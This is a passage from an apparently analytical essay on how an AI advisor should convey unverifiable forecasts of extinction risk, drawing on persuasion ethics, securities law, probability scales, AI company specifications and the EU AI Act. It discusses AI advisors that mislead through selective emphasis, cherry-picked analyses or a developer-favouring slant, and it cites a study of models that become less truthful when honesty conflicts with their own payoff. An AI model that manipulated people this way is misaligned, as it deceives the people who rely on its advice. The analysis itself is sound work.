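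Someone can resist an argument successfully without being able to answer it. A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Many educated people at the time found the scientific and legal case for it convincing. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons. He may have seen a flaw in the argument, or his Catholicism may have led him to the right answer. A habit of resisting convincing arguments will sometimes save people from a terrible idea, but it is just as effective at keeping them from accepting good ones.

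The most serious risk of resisting a convincing argument is that people may ignore a true warning. Imagine 1,000 warnings of distant catastrophes, of which 20 are true. The eloquent advisor makes a compelling case for 90% of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones, which is 18 true and 784 false. Somebody who resists them all ignores 18 real catastrophes, while somebody who acts on them all responds to about 44 false alarms for each real catastrophe. Acting could still be worthwhile if it would prevent the catastrophe and a catastrophe is more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm.

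But before the advisor said anything, there were 49 false warnings for each true one, and its eloquence only reduced that to 44. If a 2% risk of extinction justifies a grant, it did so before the conversation, so the trustee can resist the argument without ignoring the risk. The restrained advisor reduces the ratio to about five false warnings for each true one, which could easily change the decision. A trustee who resisted that advisor too would be ignoring useful evidence.

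It would also do harm if everyone resisted convincing arguments. Alexander admits that people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or believers in homeopathy. But he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Doctors handle this by waiting until repeated studies and reviews support a new idea. A foundation could similarly ask one person to pursue an alarming argument while the rest of the board stays cautious. But no clinical trial will ever settle the risk of extinction, so the board would have to set its own deadline for deciding.

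### The duty to warn and the duty of restraint

The advisor must decide how hard to push. An advisor that sees a grave risk and stays silent seems to fail everyone the risk threatens. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) adds that respect for the listener is a reason to speak, because giving people reasons on moral questions is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. On this view, an advisor that kept quiet because it doubted the trustee could handle the argument would be treating the trustee like a child.

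*Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), by the philosopher George Tsai, argues that merely offering people good reasons can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with them for their own good. Philosophers have often assumed otherwise. A speaker may give reasons because they distrust the listener's ability to recognise or weigh the evidence, and this can be both insulting and intrusive. For example, a friend who immediately explains what you should do about a difficult decision leaves you less room to think it through yourself, even if every reason is a good one.

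Other philosophers dispute this. *Paternalistic persuasion*, a paper about doctors and patients, holds that merely offering arguments without manipulation is not paternalistic. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that offering reasons can be wrong, but thinks acting against the listener's will is what makes it wrong.

The trustee asked for the advice, so they have little to complain about on either Tsai's view or Harter's. The objection is much stronger if someone asks for help with a pension plan and the advisor spends ten minutes explaining why they should worry about extinction.

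Tsai's objection also applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. In *Paternalism and intimate relationships*, he describes paternalism as interference motivated by concern for the person's own welfare. The trustee's grant is supposed to protect other people, so urging the trustee to make it is not paternalistic in that sense, though it might still be insulting. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiries in order to improve their beliefs. That description fits an advisor that keeps arguing until the trustee's estimate matches its own.

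The two duties conflict less if an advisor can warn people without making them agree. The advisor can warn the trustee by giving its estimate, its main reasons and the main reasons for doubt. Once the trustee understands all this, they have been warned, even if they still disagree.

An advisor has less reason to persist with a warning of extinction by 2100 than a neighbour has to keep knocking at a burning house until the people inside come out. Both warnings can save people only if they are believed, but the neighbour is almost certainly right, and the people inside can look for smoke. The advisor could easily be wrong, and a second hour of argument may add no new evidence. A duty to warn would also lead overconfident advisors to push hardest. If an advisor pushes hard on every risk, listeners have less reason to believe it when a risk is real.

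If the chance of extinction really were 20%, an advisor that politely dropped the subject after one conversation might look negligent afterwards. New evidence would give the advisor good reason to raise the subject again, but repeating the old argument more forcefully would not make it stronger.

### When one advisor speaks to millions

Tsai observes that paternalism is usually more insulting from an individual than from a government. An in-law who tells you to save more is criticising you, whereas an official who says that Americans should save more is addressing everyone. An AI advisor has some of the disadvantages of both, because it speaks to people one at a time about their own decisions but reaches as many of them as a government does. It also lacks the shared history that, on Tsai's account, can entitle a close friend to interfere.

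When one AI system advises so many people, they also all share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 foundations each consult a different human adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. About 100 foundations will get bad advice, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose they all consult the same AI system, which also has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. There is a 90% chance that none of them gets bad advice and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

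The expected number of mistakes is 100 whether or not the foundations share an advisor, but the harm may grow faster than the number of mistakes. Other foundations can fill the gap if 100 wrongly abandon vaccines to work on extinction, whereas nobody is left to fill it if all 1,000 do. The foundations are also less likely to notice a shared mistake, because trustees who compare notes will find that everyone else reached the same conclusion. With separate advisors, the 900 foundations that got better advice could have told the other 100 that something was wrong.

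Scale makes restraint more important for this reason, but it does not justify silence. If the advisor is right about a danger that most people have missed, it can warn all 1,000 foundations at once, and the error of staying silent would also affect them all.

A single system can also give different people different arguments. Mitchell points out that communicators who choose which audiences see which arguments can mislead people even if they use only rational persuasion. An advisor might tell one trustee about the experts' 3% and another about the superforecasters' 0.38%, depending on which figure is more likely to change that trustee's budget. This is harder for critics to answer than a public speech, which they can all hear, because somebody would first have to compare thousands of private conversations.

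A developer who finds a mistake in the system can correct it for every future user, which nobody could do for 1,000 separate human advisers. But the foundations that have already signed five-year grants may not consult the system again.

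## Rules already written for forecasters and for AI systems

Long before AI advisors existed, company executives, intelligence analysts and climate scientists gave forecasts to people who had to act before anyone knew the outcome. Lawmakers and professional bodies therefore wrote rules that forecasters can follow or break when they make the forecast. AI companies and the European Union have since written rules about persuasion by AI, some of which are harder to apply to forecasts about the year 2100.

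### What companies may tell investors

If every wrong forecast counted as fraud, executives would stop making forecasts. The US Congress therefore created a "safe harbour" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It protects forward-looking statements, such as a projection of next year's revenue, from lawsuits by private investors. A company can qualify in two main ways:

1. It labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautionary language, naming important factors that could make the results materially different.
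2. The investors fail to prove that the person responsible for the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

Both tests concern the time when the forecast was made. A court can read the warnings and examine what the executives knew then, however inaccurate the forecast turned out to be.

A well-known weakness of the first test is that companies attach long lists of boilerplate risks to every forecast, leaving courts to decide which warnings are meaningful. *Slayton v. American Express* (2010) concerned a May 2001 forecast that the company's losses on risky bonds would be much lower for the rest of the year. Two months later, the company announced a charge of $826 million. The appeals court found the warnings too vague, partly because the company had kept the same wording after learning more bad news. American Express still won because the investors had not shown that its executives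 knew the forecast was false.

The two tests are also alternatives, so many courts hold that a company that knows its forecast is false may still be protected if its warnings are good enough. One federal appeals court described this as a limited "license to defraud". Courts are stricter when a company warns that something might happen when it already has. In 1996, a judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch when the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

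These laws don't cover a conversation between an AI advisor and a trustee, but the trustee can still use the idea of a meaningful warning. "All long-range forecasts are uncertain" is boilerplate, because it is as true of an estimate of 0.1% as of one of 20%. The trustee would learn more from hearing that the advisor's figure relies on the 2022 tournament, and that many of the experts there had ties to the effective altruism movement.

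Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if it implies that the company has better grounds than it has, as when a company says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

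By the same reasoning, an advisor that says "I think the risk is 6%" implies that it has weighed the evidence with some care. The statement misleads the trustee if the advisor merely repeated a number common in its training data, or if it presents the figure as typical of informed opinion while knowing that most superforecasters give less than 1%. The trustee can object to either without knowing what will happen by 2100.

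*Omnicare* does not require speakers to disclose every fact that points the other way, because reasonable investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting facts. In a later case, the drug company Sanofi had expressed optimism that US regulators would approve a new treatment for multiple sclerosis, without mentioning that the regulators had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that this was not misleading, partly because sophisticated investors would expect regulators to discuss trial design with the company. A trustee who knows little about AI forecasting needs more disclosure than the court required of Sanofi.

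The rule is also hard to enforce. Investors have to identify specific facts about what the company did or did not look into, and outsiders usually cannot see those facts. The trustee has the same difficulty with an AI system, whose account of how it reached 6% may be wrong.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

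Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, now ties such words to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. The table compares the directive's 2015 scale with the main terms on the IPCC scale.

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
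| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The same words can mean different things on the two scales. The tournament experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "almost no chance" on the intelligence directive's. Neither scale is precise enough for a risk as small as the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is below the bottom of the directive's scale and falls under the same IPCC term as a probability a thousand times smaller.

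Broad categories also lose information about ordinary events. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that rounding nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to seven categories like the directive's made them less accurate. Superforecasters' forecasts lost the most accuracy.

The directive's more useful rule for the trustee is to report confidence separately from likelihood. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is. Someone may give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to an unknown boxer winning a match, but they should be much more confident in the first figure. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

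In January 2025, for example, the CIA said it had low confidence that the Covid-19 pandemic was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. Someone reading quickly could take this to mean that a laboratory origin was improbable, or could remember the claim about a laboratory but forget that the CIA had low confidence in it.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three things that "confidence" can refer to: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how far new information could change the estimate. An advisor could report all three to the trustee today. It might say that its estimate is 2%, that there is no direct evidence of how often such catastrophes happen, that informed estimates range from about 0.1% to 20% or more, and that nothing due by 2030 is likely to settle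 the question.

A low-confidence label can also protect the forecaster, who can claim to have been right if the event happens and cautious if it doesn't. The label is informative only if the forecaster explains what is wrong with the evidence.

### How the IPCC reports doubt

The IPCC uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. It bases confidence on how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees, and rates it in five steps from very low to very high. Readers can check the evidence and the agreement by looking at the research, without waiting to see whether the forecast comes true.

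The panel's 2021 report applied this to sea level in 2100. It put the likely rise at 0.63 to 1.01 metres if emissions are very high. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough, and gave this figure low confidence. A policymaker can therefore see both the well-supported range and the worse possibility outside it.

An AI advisor could use the same format for extinction, but the phrase "cannot be ruled out" is also useful to a persuader. It is true of almost any disaster, and the trustee cannot learn from it whether the chance is 1% or one in a billion.

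In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people in the United States sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the wording of each conveyed. People generally chose less extreme numbers than the panel intended, even when they could consult its table of definitions. A follow-up in 24 countries, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), found the same pattern. In both studies, people understood the wording better when the numerical range appeared beside it in the sentence.

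For a rare catastrophe, this mistake raises the estimate, as when a forecaster uses "very unlikely" to mean 2% and a reader takes it to mean 25%. Harris and Corner (2011) found in *Communicating Environmental Risks* that people also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, so an advisor that describes the risk of extinction only in words should expect many listeners to overestimate it.

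Words can also steer a decision without changing the estimated probability. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun asked people whether a patient should try a new migraine treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean roughly a 30% chance. The framing of a number can also sway people, but a listener who has the number can at least notice when the wording suggests a different conclusion.

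### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It was published in January 2026, is written mainly for the models, and covers much of what the trustee needs. Carlsmith is the same Joe Carlsmith who split the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps.

They want Claude to be calibrated, which for them includes never conveying more or less confidence than it has. This part of calibration does not depend on the outcome. If Claude's evidence and reasoning supported 1% but it told the trustee 6%, it would break the rule whatever happened by 2100. The rule also applies when Claude disagrees with official scientific bodies, so Claude could not simply repeat a government estimate it thought was wrong.

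The ban on deception explicitly covers technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implication. It would therefore rule out the paltering in the conspiracy experiments, which an instruction to state only accurate facts would still allow. Claude may try to change people's beliefs with evidence and good arguments, and may appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

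Askell and colleagues also give Claude a test for manipulation. It is a red flag if Claude is influencing people in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. Suppose an advisor runs five analyses and shows the trustee only the alarming one. The trustee would be annoyed to learn about the other four, so the advisor should notice the problem before the meeting, without waiting to see whether the forecast for 2100 comes true.

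The test is less useful against a sincere but overconfident advisor, who would willingly disclose everything. It also misses the prosecutor who openly chooses the test most likely to produce a conviction. It relies on the system to judge its own influence, and the trustee has reason to doubt that judgment. Askell and colleagues call it a heuristic, so they do not claim it catches every case.

The document also says Claude should protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. It should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could make opinions across society more alike. But it should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. An advisor following these rules would give the trustee an estimate if asked, and then help them test it.

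Askell and colleagues accept that people can reasonably rely on sources they cannot check, such as a good doctor, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. That condition is hard to meet for forecasts about 2100, because people who rely on a forecast of extinction get no feedback on its accuracy.

Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice, but they cannot make it deceive users in ways that could harm them. The document covers only Anthropic's general-access models. It tells Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people, which addresses the trustee's worry about the company's stake. But Anthropic admits that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

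### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising some viewpoints. Where views differ, the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. In September 2025 OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives", which bars the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

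The assistant may still persuade people who ask to be persuaded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, and OpenAI treats arguing for taxes as the right response. A trustee who says "Convince me" has asked for a one-sided case and should not mistake it for the assistant's balanced view.

The rules on uncertainty explicitly cover predictions. The assistant should express doubt whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and more clearly when the stakes are high. But by default it should use ordinary words such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This makes everyday answers easier to read, but for the trustee it brings back the problem that Budescu and colleagues found. A trustee who asks "Should we be worried about extinction?" may hear only that it is possible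 but uncertain, unless they ask for a probability.

OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Developers can use this ranking to train a model on arithmetic, but not on questions about extinction by 2100, because nobody knows the right answers to those.

The ban on misleading people, including by omission, is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI's usage policies restrict using its models to deceive others. Developers can also have the assistant argue from one point of view without the user knowing. A trustee who uses a specialised product built on OpenAI's models therefore needs to know its maker's instructions as well as OpenAI's rules.

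These details come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither announcement mentions a change to the rule about percentages.

Publishing rules does not guarantee that AI models follow them. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec is partly a target, so its models may not yet follow it perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and the scores are not directly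 comparable because the rules differ.

### Persuasion as a dangerous capability

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a model has one. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, listed persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had reached medium risk for persuasion when it stopped evaluating persuasion specifically.

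Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect in April 2025 and tracks three kinds of ability other than persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework remains in use. In August 2026, OpenAI applied it to an upcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

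Critics disagreed about what the change meant. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, and thought including it had been one of the best features of the original framework.

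The removal matters less to the trustee than it first appears, because a test of how far a model can move people's opinions does not show whether it moves them fairly. A model that explains good evidence very well would score as highly as a skilled liar. But without such a test, the public has less warning when models become much more persuasive. The limits on campaigning and lobbying don't help the trustee either, since advice about a charitable grant usually counts as neither.

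Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its safety framework in September 2025. The threshold applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google kept the category in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory, so the company may still change how it defines or measures it.

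The September announcement also tied the threshold to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is a harm's size multiplied by its probability, so in principle it can include a small change in the chance of extinction. But according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. That category covers a criminal or a government that uses a model to manipulate people. It fits less well when the model learned a slant in training that happens to suit the company that made it.

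### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal. The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To break the main rule on manipulation, an AI system must meet four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
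3. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Materially distorting people's behaviour can be either the system's objective or its effect, so regulators don't have to prove intent. A separate rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also applies only where there is significant harm.

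The trustee could gather evidence on the first two conditions right after the conversation. An invented survey is a deceptive technique, and it would impair anyone's ability to decide how to spend a grant. The third condition is harder to show because it depends on what the trustee would otherwise have done, but a record of the foundation's earlier plans would help.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to long-range forecasts. Suppose that an advisor dishonestly plays down the risk of extinction, and the trustee cancels a grant that had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. The expected loss is thousands of lives, but a court, which could only hear the case if extinction had not happened, would probably not consider such an improbable harm "reasonably likely".

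The law is easier to apply if the advisor exaggerates the risk and the trustee diverts money from vaccines. Children could fall ill within a few years, and their illness could count as significant harm even though the trustee is not the victim. Someone would still have to show that the foundation would otherwise have paid for the vaccines and that nobody else did. Requiring significant harm therefore makes exaggeration somewhat easier to punish than false reassurance, although either can be manipulative.

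The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Article 5 ban list factors that make harm significant, including its severity, scale, duration and reversibility. Extinction would rate as high as possible on all four, but these factors measure how bad a harm is, and the difficulty here is showing that it is likely. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means.

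The requirement is reasonable because, without it, regulators could fine companies for every misleading advertisement or flattering chatbot, and might end up policing ordinary arguments. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that people who test a model before release can observe what it does much more reliably than they can predict the harm it will cause. They also note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

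The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is better suited to such cumulative effects. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the most capable models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Akbulut and colleagues read both the code and Article 5 as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. But companies that sign agree to look for the risk before anyone has been harmed, and a system that gave 1,000 foundations the same slanted forecast could fit the code's description.

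Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. The AI Act still requires every company with powerful enough models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it with fines since August 2026. But a risk is systemic only if it could affect society on a large scale, so the code offers little to a single trustee who received a bad forecast.

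## A standard for an AI advisor

Existing laws and company documents cover parts of the trustee's problem, and researchers have proposed broader standards for truthful or transparent AI. But each proposal has a gap when the truth will be known too late to help the listener.

### Earlier proposals

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such. This standard is meant to let outsiders judge a system's statements without knowing what it believes or tracing the harm it did. The paper argues that requiring honesty, in the sense of saying only what one believes, would not be enough. If training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.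 An AI advisor trained this way might sincerely believe whatever forecast for 2100 suits its maker.

Evaluators then have to decide which statements are likely to be false. They can check a claim about the weather on a day next year against what the weather is usually like. For questions they cannot settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing any that are suitably unconfident. Almost all forecasts of extinction concern questions of this kind. The rule would allow "My best guess is 0.1%, though many people disagree" and also the same sentence with 20% in place of 0.1%.

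Evans and colleagues admit that a truthful system could still cherry-pick evidence. They suggest asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether the listener would change their mind after a day of independent research. That works well when a day's research would settle the matter. But participants in the 2022 tournament argued about extinction for months and barely changed their forecasts. An advisor could therefore truthfully answer "probably not" whether it had told the trustee that the risk was 0.38% or 3%.

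Tarsney doubts that follow-up questions are enough, because people may not get the chance to ask them or may ask the wrong ones. He proposes "extreme transparency", under which AI-generated content would come with the name of the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output. This would help a board member who receives a page of quotations from an AI system, since the prompt might show that the trustee had asked for something frightening. It would help the trustee less, because disclosure could reveal any hidden instructions from the developer but not a slant that the model learned in training.

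Tarsney also wants separate "defensive" AI systems to add context to what other systems write. Developers could train these to move people towards the views that people reach after sustained inquiry. But developers would have no single view to train towards on extinction, because people still disagree about it after sustained inquiry.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, who also worked on *Truthful AI*, wants developers to explain how their systems decide what to communicate, and independent evaluators to report on how truthful those systems are. He also suggests laws against paying another company to make its AI more favourable to the payer, and against AI systems that systematically contradict themselves to different audiences. These laws would still allow a developer to make its own AI more favourable to the developer, since nobody pays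 another company for that. They would also allow an advisor to tell one trustee about the specialists' 3% and another about the superforecasters' 0.38%, since the two statements don't contradict each other.

Finnveden also proposes experiments to find out which procedures and arguments tend to lead people to the truth. The results could improve advice about 2100, if what works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them.

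In the most recent proposal, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues argue that a trustworthy AI system must be competent, intellectually honest and open to being proved wrong. On request, it should show its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state what would invalidate its conclusion. An advisor can do all of this for a forecast about 2100, but the listener also needs to know how much of the forecast is still judgement that nobody can test.

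### Eight proposed rules

The following standard is a new proposal. It borrows from published work, but nobody has adopted it or tested it as a whole. It applies whenever an AI advisor gives someone an unverifiable forecast that could affect a decision.

1. Say when and how anyone could check the claim, if ever.
2. Give a probability, say how good its basis is, and report how widely informed opinion varies.
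3. Separate the premises that the listener can check from the advisor's own judgement.
4. Present the strongest opposing case.
5. Keep the size of the stakes apart from the probability.
6. Disclose interests, including the developer's.
7. Leave the listener's credence no further from the evidence than the advisor's own.
8. Name near-term signs that would change the forecast, and do not press for irreversible action.

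### Stating the claim (rules 1 to 3)

An advisor must say exactly what a claim is before it can say how to check it (rule 1). For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The institute counts only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, while MIT's list includes risks such as fraud and discrimination. An advisor breaks rule 1 if it tells the trustee that "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" without naming the event or the date.

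A company that wants people to ignore a risk could abuse this rule by constantly reminding them that nobody can check the warnings. But nobody can check a reassurance about 2100 either, and the advisor has to say so in both cases.

Rule 2 calls for the spread of opinion as well as a probability because AI systems agree with one another far more than people do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He compared their answers with those 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in an earlier survey.

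| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. A trustee who consulted several chat systems might then conclude that the question was nearly settled. The answers also varied when he repeated the question. Only about half of the variation in single answers came from stable differences between models and their settings, so reporting 9.7% implies more precision than an advisor has.

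The trustee also needs to know how well supported the number is. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that researchers don't yet know how AI forecasters' success on traditional questions declines on other kinds. An advisor breaks rule 2 if it offers a good short-range record as grounds for accepting its figure for 2100. The record may also be a team's rather than the advisor's own. In the contest where a team of ten bots tied with the professionals, Wilson found that professionals took the top four individual places.

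Narayanan and Kapoor would object that probabilities like these are too unreliable to inform policy, so an advisor should refuse to give one. But the trustee still has to set a budget, and an advisor that recommends moving half of it without giving a probability is hiding the estimate its recommendation relies on. If the advisor's evidence is too weak to support a single figure, it can give a wide range.

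Rule 3 separates checkable premises from judgement because the trustee can test the premises but has to take the judgement on trust. Marchal and colleagues note that current models often confuse established fact, inference, opinion and speculation. An advisor breaks the rule if it says "Research shows that advanced AI will seek power." The trustee can look up an experiment in which a model sought power, but the claim about future systems is a judgement.

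Accurate premises can make a weak judgement next to them seem credible. An AI system's explanation may also differ from how it actually reached its answer, since Marchal and colleagues warn that models can produce plausible reasons for an answer already reached. The trustee can still check whether the stated premises support 2%, and should reject the figure if they do not. Even if they do, a hidden slant may have determined which premises the advisor chose, and applying rule 3 cannot reveal that.

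### Opponents, stakes and interests (rules 4 to 6)

An advisor could obey the first three rules and still take all its facts from one side, so rule 4 requires the strongest opposing case. People can argue that an estimate of 2% is too high or too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, which is a reason for a lower estimate. Optimists and pessimists also agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, which supports a higher one.

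An advisor would breach the standard if it rebutted only the weakest critics, such as people who think AI will never improve, and then claimed that the critics have no answer. The main worry about rule 4 is that an AI might argue so well for a view it considers wrong that it convinces the trustee. The advisor can reduce that risk by saying how much weight it gives the opposing case and why. If it cannot explain why it remains unconvinced, it should change its own estimate.

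Rule 5, on stakes, guards against a form of pressure that people may notice and still give in to. El-Sayed and colleagues describe two kinds of manipulation. One bypasses reasoning by working outside awareness, and the other counters it by triggering feelings that contradict a person's considered judgement. "Eight billion lives are at stake, so you can't call this a small risk" can work in the second way, even though the number of lives is not evidence of how likely extinction is.

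A critic might reply that every sensible decision multiplies probability by stakes, so it is artificial to keep them apart. But multiplying them requires separate numbers, and the trustee needs a third as well: how much the grant would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 2% and the grant would remove one ten-thousandth of it. The average number of lives saved is

0.02 × 0.0001 × 8 billion = 16,000

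The one ten-thousandth is probably the weakest figure here, and the trustee has no chance to dispute it if the advisor talks only about eight billion lives.

In economics, Crawford and Sobel's theory of "cheap talk" models the problem behind rule 6, on interests. An adviser knows something that the listener cannot check, and wants a somewhat different decision from the one that is best for the listener. Suppose the best share of the budget to move is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the adviser always wants to move 10 percentage points more than that. If the trustee believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 percentage points to each one.

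A trustee who knows about this bias can still learn whether the best share is below or above 30%, but nothing more precise. The trustee moves 15% if the adviser says "below" and 65% if the adviser says "above", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If the best share is exactly 30%, the adviser wants the trustee to move 40%, which is 25 points from both. The adviser prefers the 15% move if the best share is lower and the 65% move if it is higher, and so gains nothing by lying. If the bias is 25 points or more, the adviser cannot credibly convey anything.

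*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this model to test whether language models stay truthful when honesty conflicts with their own payoff. The researchers told the language models how many ranges the theory allows. Those that reason before answering named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. Those without that ability did so in at most 0.5%. A trustee therefore cannot assume that an advisor with a conflict of interest will pass on as much of the truth as it could.

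An advisor that says "I have no stake in your decision" breaks rule 6 if its developer has a stake. Disclosing the stake may achieve little, because the trustee does not know which decision would benefit the company and may even trust the advisor more for being candid. This is the best objection to the rule, and it is largely right. Disclosure at least gives the trustee a reason to consult somebody with different interests, but it does not correct a slant in the advice, so somebody will have to test for slant separately.

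### Where the conversation should end (rules 7 and 8)

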